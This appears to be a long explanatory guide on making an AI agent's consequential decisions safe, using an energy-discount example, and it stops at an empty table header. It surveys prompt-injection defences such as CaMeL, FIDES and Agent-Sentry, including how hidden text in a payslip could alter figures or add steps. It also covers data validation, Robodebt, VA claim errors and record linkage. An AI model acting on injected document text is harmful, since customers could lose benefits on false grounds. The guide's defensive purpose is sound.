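Suppose the payroll firm confirms that the customer's regular pay is £1,500 a month. The supplier should store that figure as a new trusted value, with the firm's name and the date, and leave the photo untrusted. If the supplier endorsed the whole photo, any hidden text in it would become trusted along with the pay figure.

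Garby and colleagues make endorsement, which raises the trust label on data, an explicit command in the agent's program, so that an auditor can find every place where it happens. They also prove that endorsement does not weaken the separate labels that protect secrets. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, one version of their agent completed 75% with endorsement and 62.5% without it. Each figure comes from only 48 runs, so the gap could be due to chance. But three of the sixteen tasks require the agent to act on the contents of a file, which these rules prevent unless something can raise the file's label.

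In Garby and colleagues' system, the planning model writes the endorsements before it sees any outside data. This prevents an injected instruction from adding one, but they concede that an over-permissive planner can still endorse freely. It seems safer for the supplier to let only the gate raise a label, and only after a check the supplier has named in advance.

### CaMeL: a program decides the steps first

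*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which divides the work between two language models. The planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents and returns values, but cannot call tools. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its origin and permitted uses, and checks a policy before each tool call.

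To check the discount, the program might fetch the latest payslip, have the quarantined model read the monthly pay, multiply it by twelve and propose withdrawing the discount if the result is above the limit. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the system, an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable. Hidden text in a payslip therefore can't add a step that renews the discount for ten years. It can still change the monthly pay from £1,900 to £900, and only the tag on that figure stops the case from being decided on the false amount.

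Planning everything first means the planning model must write code to handle each tool's output before seeing any, so someone has to document the output's format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, reports that the system was of little use without such descriptions and calls writing them a modest, one-time job. That seems right for a billing database. Payslip layouts differ between payroll programs, so for payslips the supplier would have to fix the format of the quarantined model's answer instead.

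Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, report that CaMeL originally solved 77% of the evaluated tasks with provable security. The undefended agent solved 84% in the same evaluation, which used AgentDojo. Two other groups later reran CaMeL and found a much larger loss, though both were promoting a rival system. When Garby and colleagues reran it on the banking tasks with two newer models, it completed 66.7% and 70.8% with its policy checks off, and 37.5% with either model when they were on. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with the checks on. The banking tasks are unusually hard for this kind of defence because many of them ask the agent to read a file and do what it says.

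### FIDES: hide the data, and pay a price to look

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the agent change its plan as it goes. It hides untrusted values behind variable names, and the agent can query a quarantined model about them. The agent can also read a value directly, but FIDES then lowers the conversation's trust label and refuses later calls that require trusted data.

In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, none succeeded, after the researchers excluded three that the benchmark had wrongly counted. FIDES with checks also completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent, and the size of the drop again depended on the kind of work. It completed 59.0% of the office tasks (75.0% for the undefended agent), 41.0% of the travel tasks (70.0%), 52.5% of the banking tasks (98.8%)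 and 47.6% of the Slack tasks (93.3%). It still completed more tasks than the basic agent with the same checks in every category except travel. Costa and colleagues attribute some of the failures to GPT-4o confusing the names of hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

These percentages make tracking look worse than it would be for the supplier. Kolluri and colleagues point out that such tests count a blocked task as a failure, while letting the undefended agent do anything without approval. In a real organisation, a person would have to approve the undefended agent's important actions, and could also approve a call that the labels had blocked. For the discount, it is normal for the gate to block a withdrawal, and the case then goes to someone who can call the employer.

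### Agent-Sentry: the model reports its own sources

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from earlier legitimate runs what an agent normally does, and blocks actions that fall outside the pattern. A classifier first looks at the sequence of tool calls and the source of each argument. If it can't decide, the system checks sensitive arguments, such as account numbers, against a list of values from past runs. A language model judges the remaining cases by comparing the action with the user's request.

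Agent-Sentry doesn't require anyone to write policies or label each piece of data, although someone still has to sort the tools into trusted and untrusted ones. On runs the system had not seen, its rules allowed 87.1% of harmless runs and blocked 93.2% of successful attacks. A machine-learning version allowed only 69.1% of harmless runs, which Sequeira and colleagues attribute to the small number of them (126) in the benchmark data. The paper's summary gives higher figures for the rules, 95.1% and 94.3%, which look far better than CaMeL's, but the researchers fitted those rules to the same runs on which they tested them.

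| System and tester | Test | Harmless work that got through | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, original evaluation | AgentDojo | 77% (undefended: 84%) | Guarantee by design, with exceptions |
| CaMeL, Garby and colleagues | AgentDojo, banking only | 37.5% | None succeeded in completed runs |
| CaMeL, Sequeira and colleagues | AgentDojo and a second benchmark, AgentDyn | 31.0% | 99.3% blocked |
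| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 41.0% to 59.0%, depending on the suite | None succeeded |
| Agent-Sentry, Sequeira and colleagues | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, unseen runs | 87.1% | 93.2% blocked |

Readers can't tell from the rows which system is best, because the models, tasks and measures differ. For instance, Agent-Sentry's percentage is the share of recorded harmless runs that it would have let through, and it did not have to complete any tasks itself.

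For a consequential decision, it matters who records the provenance. In CaMeL and FIDES, the program that fetches a document attaches the label, and no text in the document can change it. Agent-Sentry instead asks the agent's own model to state the source of each argument when it makes a call. A payslip that can mislead the model about the income can also mislead it about the source of that figure. Agent-Sentry acknowledges that these reports are unreliable, and its software checks whether a value the model claims to have copied appears in the named source. That check would catch a false claim about the £1,900 but would not help with the £22,800, which the agent calculated and which appears in no document.

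The rule-based version of Agent-Sentry also allows any action that none of its rules covers. This default keeps an office assistant usable, but a supplier would need to reverse it for withdrawing a discount, where an unfamiliar case is a reason to stop. The system could still serve as an alarm in addition to labels that a program has attached.

### Approving the data once instead of every action

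Labels can also reduce how often an agent has to ask a person for approval. Kolluri and colleagues built a planner called Prudentia on top of FIDES that takes the label rules into account when it plans. It can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that follows from it. In their example, an email contains ten tasks, and the user approves the email once instead of approving ten separate calls before the agent carries them out.

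With OpenAI's o4-mini, FIDES would have needed 36.8 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and Prudentia would have needed 19.2, while the share of tasks completed was about the same (75.7% and 73.2%). With GPT-5, the count fell from 41.3 for FIDES to 7.3 for Prudentia, and Prudentia completed 72.7% of the tasks without any approval, compared with 57.1% for FIDES. But with the older GPT-4o, the count rose from 7.8 for FIDES to 23.8 for Prudentia, so the gain depends on a model that can follow the rules.

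The researchers counted approvals from the agents' logs, without human participants, and assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful run. The counts therefore measure how often the software would interrupt someone, not whether that person would notice a bad document. This matters because a single endorsement permits more than a single approval does. If an employee at the supplier endorsed the broker's whole file with one click, the count would show far fewer interruptions, but the agent could then withdraw discounts from thousands of households. In the high tier, it is safer to endorse one household's figure at a time. The supplier can ask for fewer approvals in the lower tiers, where a mistaken endorsement does little harm.

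### Who assigns the labels

Researchers have made different assumptions about who decides which label each source gets. Wang, Li and Tian coded eight papers on trust labels, as part of a survey of 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins up to April 2026. By their coding, CaMeL relies on end users to say what they trust, FIDES relies on security experts, and several others rely on developers or administrators to label each tool when they install it. One design needs labels only on the inputs and on the places where data could do harm, and derives the other labels from those.

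The survey also classifies systems by how labels spread. In some designs, labels follow the data through every operation. In others, they spread only where the data affected the result, and in one, people set them by hand and they don't spread at all. The survey says that CaMeL's language model passes the labels on. This looks like a mistake, since *CaMeLoT* and Garby and colleagues both describe an interpreter passing them on.

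None of the 21 products offered trust labels to its users. Wang, Li and Tian think this is partly because of the effort involved and partly because people don't naturally think about data in terms of labels and flows. Their count excludes labels that a product uses internally, such as those in Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer, and it relies on public documentation, so actual use may be wider. The energy supplier doesn't need its customers to understand labels. Its engineers can write a starting label for each field of its three main sources in an afternoon or two. Keeping that list correct as new tools arrive will take more work.

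### The Rule of Two

An organisation that can't build any of this can still follow the "Agents Rule of Two", which Meta published in 2025. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. If the job needs all three, the agent's actions must be approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

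The discount agent has all three, because it reads uploads, sees private income data and can change tariffs. The supplier could have a person approve the agent's actions, or split the job between two sessions. The first would read the uploads and extract figures, but could not change anything. The second would change tariffs, but see only figures that someone had confirmed.

The rule needs no tracking, so it is easy to apply at the design stage and to explain to a manager. But it applies to the whole session, so it would put the reminders under the same supervision as the withdrawals. Its effect also depends heavily on what the company calls untrustworthy. A supplier that regards its broker as a contracted partner could decide that the broker's file doesn't count as untrustworthy, and the agent could then act on street averages without supervision.

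### Trusted data can still be wrong

All of these methods are mainly meant to stop outsiders from steering an agent, so a decision can pass them and still be bad. Costa and colleagues found such a case in their tests. A task asked the agent to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction amounts and dates were trusted, but the descriptions were untrusted and therefore hidden. The agent judged a large amount suspicious without opening the descriptions, and changed the password. The software allowed this because everything the agent had read was trusted.

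The discount agent could do the same by ignoring the payslip and relying only on the billing records. Its proposal would be labelled trusted, even though those records contain nothing about income. The supplier should therefore label facts as trusted or untrusted for a particular purpose, so that the billing records can count as trusted for payments and untrusted for income.

Labels also don't help when the user has told the agent to rely on the document. In 1,296 attacked runs of Garby and colleagues' agent, two attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The planner had endorsed the file, as the task required. CaMeL's evaluation included the same kind of case, which its developers say the system isn't meant to prevent. Sequeira and colleagues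 likewise say that Agent-Sentry won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks like a real one.

Labels also don't catch a model's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues say that tracking can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not against a model that invents something or misreads its task. The mistake over the back pay in the bakery customer's payslip is of that kind. Even if the payroll firm had signed the payslip and the supplier had marked every figure in it as trusted, the calculation would still give £22,800 (twelve times £1,900), and the software would let the withdrawal through.

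## Validating data before a decision uses it

The supplier needs validation to catch mistakes like the one over the bakery customer's back pay. Validation tests whether data is well formed, plausible, current, consistent and suited to the decision. Ordinary code can run most of these tests, but people have to decide whether the data answers the question.

### Six checks in order

The supplier can run the quickest checks first, so that nobody has to review a payslip with no date. In the table, "block" means the gate stops the withdrawal on this evidence, and a reviewer can't approve it until someone supplies better evidence. "Review" means the evidence is there and a person has to judge it. The discount continues in both cases.

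| Check | Example of a failure | Who can run it | What happens to a proposed withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and completeness | The pay field is blank or contains a name | A program | Block, and ask for a new copy |
| Plausible range | Monthly pay of £190,000 | A program | Block if the value is impossible, review if it is only unusual |
| Freshness | The payslip is 14 months old | A program | Block, and ask for newer evidence |
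| Agreement with other fields and records | Pay for the year doesn't fit pay for the month | A program finds the conflict, a person explains it | Review, then independent verification if the documents can't settle it |
| Comparison with the source document | The software read £1,900 where the payslip has £1,500 | A program compares two readings, a person looks at the original | Review, or block if the original is illegible |
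| Fitness for the question | A street average stands in for one household's income | People decide for each source, a program enforces the decision | Exclude the data and run the gate again |

These actions are for the high tier. An agent needs little more than a valid account number and date to send a reminder that proof of income expires soon.

A program checks format and completeness by testing whether the pay field holds an amount, the dates are valid and every required field has a value. The main risk is that the software may fill a blank with last year's income or the broker's estimate, which then looks like any other value and can pass all the later checks. The software should leave the field blank until someone supplies the missing information.

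Range checks need two sets of limits. A pay date in the future is impossible, so it blocks the case. Pay of three times last year's amount is unusual but possible, so a person should review it. These checks catch large errors, such as a lost decimal point that turns £1,900.00 into £190,000. They can't catch the £22,800 in the bakery case, because many households have that income. Near the £20,000 limit, an error of a few thousand pounds can change the decision without looking odd.

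To check freshness, the program calculates how much time passed between the date the fact was true and the date of the decision. The supplier might accept payslips for three months and benefit letters until their renewal date. A document that is too old blocks the withdrawal, because a reviewer can't make it newer. Some events make a document out of date sooner. For example, if the customer reports that she has lost her job, last week's payslip is already out of date.

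### What agreement between fields can reveal

British payslips usually give the pay for the tax year so far as well as the pay for the month. The bakery customer's March payslip is the last of the tax year. If she earned £1,500 in each of the first 11 months and £1,900 in March, the year's total is

11 × £1,500 + £1,900 = £18,400.

The software's figure of £22,800 is about 24% higher than the £18,400 the bakery paid her over the year. A rule that flags any gap above 10% would send the case to review, and the reviewer would find the back pay without calling the payroll firm. The £18,400 is also the better figure because it doesn't depend on a guess about the other months. The comparison works only if she worked there all year, so the program also needs her start date.

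A conflict between two records does not show which one is wrong, and both may be correct. They may describe different periods, or one may list pay before tax and the other pay after tax. The software may also have matched records that belong to different people. The gate should therefore treat a conflict as a reason to investigate, never as proof against the customer.

### Comparing the extracted value with the document

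When software reads a scanned payslip, it can misread a digit or read a number correctly but take it from the wrong box. Extraction programs often attach a confidence score to each value, but the score can be high in the second case if the number is clearly printed. A second program can read the same image, and the case goes to a person if the two readings differ. Both programs can make the same mistake, so for a withdrawal it is safer to show the reviewer the part of the image containing each figure that the decision depends on.

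Small error rates add up over several fields. Suppose, for illustration, that the software reads each field correctly 99% of the time, that errors are independent, and that each withdrawal depends on five fields. It would read all five correctly in 0.99⁵ ≈ 95.1% of cases. At 200 withdrawals a day, about ten would depend on at least one misread field.

The customer can also check the reading if the supplier shows it to her. Before the withdrawal, the supplier could write to her, "We read your March payslip as £1,900 a month and estimated your yearly income as £22,800." She is likely to spot the back pay at once, which she couldn't do if the letter mentioned only "the information you provided."

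### The survivor benefits of the US Department of Veterans Affairs

Software can also make a wrong decision when it reads a word correctly but the next rule assigns that word the wrong meaning. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from their service. In 2020 it began to phase in software that decides some of these claims. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), the system, which is not an AI agent, extracts data from scanned death certificates and applications, then applies predefined rules. If a claim meets every rule, the system can grant it, authorise the payment and write the letter without human involvement. All other claims go to staff, so the software cannot refuse a claim.

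The inspectors examined a sample of 160 grants from September 2023 to August 2024 and found nine with errors that affected payments. From these they estimated that about 418 of some 8,100 grants had such errors, worth $6.7 million. The estimates are very uncertain because they rest on only nine errors, and the 90% confidence interval for the money runs from $1.6 million to $11.8 million. The inspectors therefore reported cautious lower limits of 2% of decisions and $2.7 million.

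The inspectors' $2.7 million total covers both overpayments and underpayments. The errors behind it include deaths wrongly labelled as service-related, wrong start dates, failures to verify claimants' eligibility, and failures to give surviving spouses an allowance for a caregiver. Nieberg (2026), in *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims*, describes the total more narrowly, as overpayments for the wrongly labelled deaths.

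One case Nieberg describes shows the problem with rules. A veteran died in 2023, and the system approved payments totalling $22,692 two days after the family filed a claim. It had linked hypertension (high blood pressure) with pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs). The inspectors pointed out that these are different conditions and that linking them would have required a medical opinion.

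Software can make this kind of mistake by dropping the word "pulmonary" during extraction, or by reading both terms correctly and applying a rule that accepts any diagnosis containing "hypertension". Comparing the extracted text with the certificate would catch the dropped word but not the loose rule. To avoid the second error, the program needs a list of exact diagnoses it may treat as equivalent, and it must send every other pair to someone with medical training. The energy supplier has the same problem with benefit letters. In Britain, Pension Credit goes to pensioners on low incomes, but the State Pension also goes to people with high incomes. A rule that searches letters for "pension" would confuse the two.

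The VA Office of Inspector General attributes the deficiencies to flaws in the automation's rules and processes, and warns that they will recur because the system applies the same rules each time. A faulty rule will give the same wrong answer for every similar certificate, whereas a clerk might confuse two diagnoses only once. The inspectors found similar errors when they reviewed 20 more decisions from September and October 2025. Their recommendation to fix the automation remains open.

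The survivors also had little chance of noticing a misreading. The inspectors estimated that at least 8,000 decisions or letters did not document the evidence as the law requires, and most decisions listed only the death certificate. An analyst reported this defect in April 2020, and the department closed the report that month without fixing it. The benefits administration disputes part of the criticism and says its automated decisions comply with all legal requirements, though its own staff agreed with the findings about missing evidence.

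### Robodebt: annual income for a fortnightly question

Unlike the VA's software, which sometimes got a fact wrong, Australia's Robodebt scheme did its damage largely with accurate data. The scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments from people who had declared too little income. The Department of Human Services had records of the earnings people declared to it each fortnight and of the yearly earnings their employers reported to the tax office.

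The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department divided a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared for each one. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that the declaration was correct. If the person didn't, it demanded repayment of the benefits that the supposed extra income would have ruled out.

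Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job. She earns nothing in the other 13 and claims benefits, truthfully declaring an income of zero.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | A$0 each | A$26,000 |
| What averaging attributes to her | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each | A$26,000 |

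The total is correct to the dollar, and every fortnightly figure is wrong. Averaging makes it look as if she hid A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rule), the false overpayment is

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850.

The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435. She owes nothing.

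Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, had a similar year. She worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student benefit, but the department averaged her income over the whole year.

Averaging gives the right answer only if people earn the same amount every fortnight, and hardly any did. Peter Whiteford, who analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme, reports on Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income over the financial year. The share was around 5% for the main unemployment and student benefits, and 5% to 10% for parents. More than 80% of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over A$200 a fortnight. If the department had run this test before the launch, it would have learned that its central assumption was false for at least nine in ten of the people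 with earnings.

### How a reason to investigate became proof of debt

The department had compared the same two sets of records for years without this result. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview from the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Before Robodebt, staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, chosen for the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to give exact payment details. In effect, a mismatch between the records led to a review and, where needed, independent verification.

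Robodebt removed most of that work. It covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. A discrepancy now led to a debt unless the person explained it, so the department was treating missing answers as evidence. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses. The scheme also went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Other people logged in and confirmed their yearly total because it was true, but the department hadn't warned them that it would spread the total over fortnights in which they hadn't worked.

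From September 2016 the system sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files staff had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online process. The software also sometimes failed to match employers' names and counted the same earnings twice, which a check for duplicates might have caught. But removing every such error would not have fixed the scheme, because it would still have divided a year's income by 26.

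Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in late 2014 that averaging income might not be consistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. The Cabinet proposal of March 2015 did not mention averaging. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that he was satisfied the system raised accurate debts from the available information. That was nearly true of the arithmetic, but testing whether software follows its rules can't show that the rules use the wrong kind of data.

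Dishonesty also played a part. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues during the preparation of the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. The government had received something close to a fitness check in the 2014 advice and went ahead anyway.

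In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over the same period. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt scheme* puts repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion, including a further A$475 million settlement that then still needed court approval.

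### Testing fitness before the first case

The energy supplier's calculation, like Robodebt's, assumes equal pay in every period. The supplier multiplies one month's pay by twelve, while Robodebt divided a year's pay by 26. A simple way to expose such assumptions is to write out, in the same terms, what the decision needs and what the data measures.

| | What the decision needs | What the payslip gives | What the broker's file may give |
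|---|---|---|---|
| Whose income | Everyone in this household | One earner | An average household in the street |
| Which income | All income that the scheme's rules count | Pay from one job | Unknown |
| Which period | The past 12 months | One month, or the tax year so far | Unknown |

Each difference needs a defensible conversion. Converting one earner's income to household income requires a statement about who else lives in the household, and converting one month's income to a year's requires evidence of steady pay. The broker's street average has no such conversion, so the supplier has to exclude it from withdrawals.

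The supplier can do most of this once for each source, before any case arrives. People who know the scheme's rules list which sources may be used for which questions. This is a judgement about what the data means, so it shouldn't be left to the agent or to the team that has promised the savings. The gate then enforces the list. If an agent cites the broker's file in a proposed withdrawal, the gate refuses the withdrawal without anyone having to spot the problem again. The list should therefore be harder to ignore than the advice of the 2014 lawyers, who could only advise.

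Some cases will still need individual judgement. A payslip from a seasonal job is generally an acceptable source, but it is poor evidence of a year's income, so a reviewer has to decide how much weight to give it.

Written assumptions also help outsiders find mistakes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agencies document the basis for the assumptions and inputs behind such compliance measures, including data sources. For Robodebt, one entry would have been "people earn the same amount every fortnight", which a welfare adviser could have contradicted from experience.

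### What the EU's AI Act asks of data

The AI Act puts a similar exercise into law for high-risk systems, from the dates in 2027 and 2028 that the EU has now set. Article 10 covers the data that developers use to build a system, and Article 26(4) covers the data that an organisation feeds into it. (Article 10 also mentions "validation data", which in machine learning means data for tuning a model and has nothing to do with the checks above.)

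The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. It requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers' data management must cover where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and what the data is assumed to measure and represent. Developers must also identify gaps that prevent compliance. If a system involves no model training, the data-quality requirements apply only to its testing data.

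The organisation that uses the system, the "deployer", has a much shorter duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, as far as it controls that data. If the supplier's agent counted as high-risk, this duty would probably cover the broker's file, since the supplier chooses to buy it. The supplier has less control over a customer's upload, though it decides which documents to accept.

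Paragraph 4 doesn't mention accuracy, freshness or correct extraction. A misread payslip could be relevant to the decision and still give the wrong income, so the supplier needs the other checks whether or not the paragraph requires them. The word "relevant" fits the failure in Robodebt, where annual income was a poor guide to income in a particular fortnight. "Representative" makes more sense for a file covering thousands of households than for one person's payslip.

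Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions. If the system depends on bought data, a deployer who monitors only its output may not discover a problem until after the system has made wrong decisions.

### When a whole feed changes

Suppose the broker stops taking incomes from recent loan applications and fills the file with neighbourhood averages instead, without telling its customers. Each row still has a valid format, a plausible amount and a recent date. The change is visible only in the file as a whole, so the supplier has to test each delivery before the gate accepts any row from it.

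Simple counts catch a good deal: the number of rows, the share of blanks, the number of different income values and the share of households above the £20,000 limit. Neighbourhood averages would repeat the same few values again and again. A more general measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two distributions:

*D* = max |*F*ₒₗd(*x*) − *F*ₙₑw(*x*)|, over all incomes *x*.

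Here *F*(*x*) is the share of households with an estimated income of at most *x*. If 12% of the discount households had estimated incomes above £20,000 in the old file and 31% do in the new one, *F*(£20,000) has fallen from 0.88 to 0.69, so *D* is at least 0.19.

The supplier should set the alarm by the size of *D*, not by statistical significance. With 100,000 households in each file, the usual 5% test would flag any *D* above about 0.006, so ordinary pay rises would trigger the alarm. Comparing past deliveries that turned out to be sound is a better way to estimate normal variation. An alarm at 0.05 might then be reasonable.

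Even a perfect comparison of distributions misses some serious faults. If the income column slips by one row, the file still contains the same incomes, so *D* is practically zero. The program therefore also has to compare each household's estimate with its previous one. If 4% of estimates normally change by more than a quarter between deliveries and this time 60% do, something has gone wrong with the file.

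It also helps to keep a sample of households whose incomes the supplier has recently confirmed. If the old file was within 10% of the confirmed income for 240 out of 300 households, and the new file is that close for only 130, the broker's method has become worse for this purpose, whatever the distributions look like. Unlike the other comparisons, this one checks the estimates against known incomes, so it can also reveal a file that was bad from the first delivery.

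An alarm should block withdrawals that rely on the feed rather than send each one to review, because a reviewer who sees a single row cannot tell that the method behind it has changed. Someone has to contact the broker and find out what triggered the alarm. If the cause is harmless, such as a rise in the minimum wage, the supplier can accept the file. The supplier's contract should require the broker to announce changes of method, but the tests are still necessary because the broker may not know that one of its sources has changed.

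Detecting slow changes requires a fixed baseline. If estimates rise by 1% a month for no good reason, each delivery looks almost the same as the last, but after a year the estimates are nearly 13% too high. The supplier should compare each file with both the previous delivery and a baseline from an earlier period when the data was sound, and replace that baseline only after a person has approved the change.

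An update to the supplier's software for reading payslips may also make it take the pay figure from a different box. Testing the new version on stored payslips with known values would reveal this before it affects a customer.

Counting proposed withdrawals is a last safeguard against faults that these tests were not designed to catch. If the agent normally proposes 200 a day and suddenly proposes 600, the gate should hold all 600 until someone finds the cause.

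## Confirming a database match before acting against a person

A broker's file can pass every test on arrival and still do harm if the supplier matches a row to the wrong household. The supplier and the broker share no customer number, so software has to work out from names, birth dates and addresses whether a row describes the bakery customer or somebody else. Because the match is an informed guess, the supplier should confirm both the match and the income in the row before taking money away from anyone.

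### How software links two records

Statisticians call this record linkage. Much of it still relies on a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians in Canada, published in 1969 as *A Theory for Record Linkage*. The software compares two records field by field, and for each field it needs two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if both records describe the same person. Typing errors, marriages and house moves keep it below 1.
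- *u* is the chance that the field agrees if they describe different people. It is above 0 because strangers can share a surname or a birthday.

A field that agrees gets the weight log₂(*m*/*u*), and a field that disagrees gets log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)). The software adds the weights, and each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

Suppose a row in the broker's file has the bakery customer's surname but a different birth date.

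| Field | Result | *m* | *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.01 | log₂(0.95 / 0.01) ≈ +6.6 |
| Birth date | Disagrees | 0.98 | 0.003 | log₂(0.02 / 0.997) ≈ −5.6 |
| Total | | | | ≈ +0.9 |

(A *u* of 0.003 is about the chance that two strangers share a day and month of birth. Including the year would make it much smaller, but the weight for a disagreement would hardly change.)

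Fellegi and Sunter use two cut-offs. The software links pairs that score above the upper one and rejects pairs that score below the lower one. Pairs in between go to clerical review, where a person compares the two records. The cut-offs depend on what rates of false links and missed links the organisation will accept, and Fellegi and Sunter proved that their rule sends the fewest pairs to review at those rates. With cut-offs of −3 and +8, for example, the customer's pair would go to review. A clerk might see that the broker swapped the day and the month, or that the row belongs to the customer's sister.

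The total is not itself a probability, because that also depends on how many candidates there were:

odds after the comparison = odds before × 2^(total weight).

If the software compared the customer with 20 rows from her postcode, one of which is hers, the odds that any given row was hers were 1 to 19 before the comparison. The total of +0.9 multiplies those odds by 1.9, so the probability that the link is correct is about 9%. If it compared her with 10,000 rows from the whole town, the same total gives a probability of about 0.02%. A cut-off that works within a postcode can therefore be far too lax for a region.

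Adding the weights also assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, but in families they don't. A mother and daughter at one address share a surname because they are related. If a matching address has an *m* of 0.9 and a *u* of 0.001, it adds 9.8 points and raises the pair's score to +10.7, above the upper cut-off. The software would then record the mother's income as the daughter's. For withdrawals, the supplier could add a rule that a pair with conflicting birth dates doesn't count as a match until someone has explained the conflict.

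### When the name is the only evidence

The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) arose from a database search that compared only first and last names. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, ran the search for an alert it sold to businesses, which warned that a customer might be on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans generally may not do business. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California. The dealer ran a credit check, saw the alert and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car.

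A shared name is weak evidence of a match when millions of people are compared with a list. The Treasury list often includes birth dates, and a different birth date would have lowered the match score by several points. TransUnion did not compare birth dates, so it ignored much of the evidence against a match.

The class action covered 8,185 people with such an alert in their files. The Court held by five votes to four that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses had suffered a concrete enough harm to sue over the inaccurate alerts. The other 6,332 alerts were no more reliable, but nobody had acted on them.

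### Why most flags for a rare condition can be wrong

Even when the software links the right records, a check for something rare can produce mostly false flags. Suppose an organisation screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 are ineligible. The check flags 95% of the ineligible people (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.5% of everyone else (its specificity).

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
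|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 4,995 | 5,945 |

Only 950 / 5,945 ≈ 16% of the flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of people who are ineligible, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of correct flags is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

The false flags outnumber the true ones because the eligible group is 999 times as large. For nine in ten flags to be right, specificity would have to reach about 99.99%.

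Screening only people the organisation already has reason to doubt also improves the result. If there are 10,000 such people and 500 are ineligible, the same check flags 475 correctly and about 48 wrongly, so 91% of its flags are right. This works only if the reason for doubt does not depend on the same faulty records as the check.

### What makes a confirmation independent

A second check is valuable if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If the organisation checks the 5,945 flagged people against another equally accurate source, the result depends heavily on how many errors that source copied from the first.

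| False flags that the second source shares | True cases left | False flags left | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 903 | 25 | 97% |
| Half | 903 | 2,510 | 26% |
| All, because it is a copy | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |

Two databases that get a fact from the same source count as one source, even if they carry different organisations' names. A checker can usually find this out by tracing the fact back to its origin in both provenance records.

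Records from different organisations can all describe the wrong person if the software looked them up with the same wrong identifier. If it has confused the customer with her sister, the sister's employer, bank and tax record will all confirm the sister's income. The supplier should therefore check that the records belong to the customer before using them to confirm her income.

The wording of a question can also make a confirmation unreliable. A payroll clerk asked "Does she earn £22,800 a year?" may agree without looking. To answer "What did you pay her in each of the last twelve months?", the clerk has to open the file, and the answer would reveal the back pay.

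Police have had to work out similar rules for face recognition software, which compares a photo with a collection and returns the most similar faces. In a Detroit watch theft case, the software matched a still from a shop's security video to Robert Williams's old driving-licence photo. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photos, and police arrested him in January 2020. He was innocent and spent about 30 hours in custody.

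| Rule | What is not enough | What must be added |
|---|---|---|
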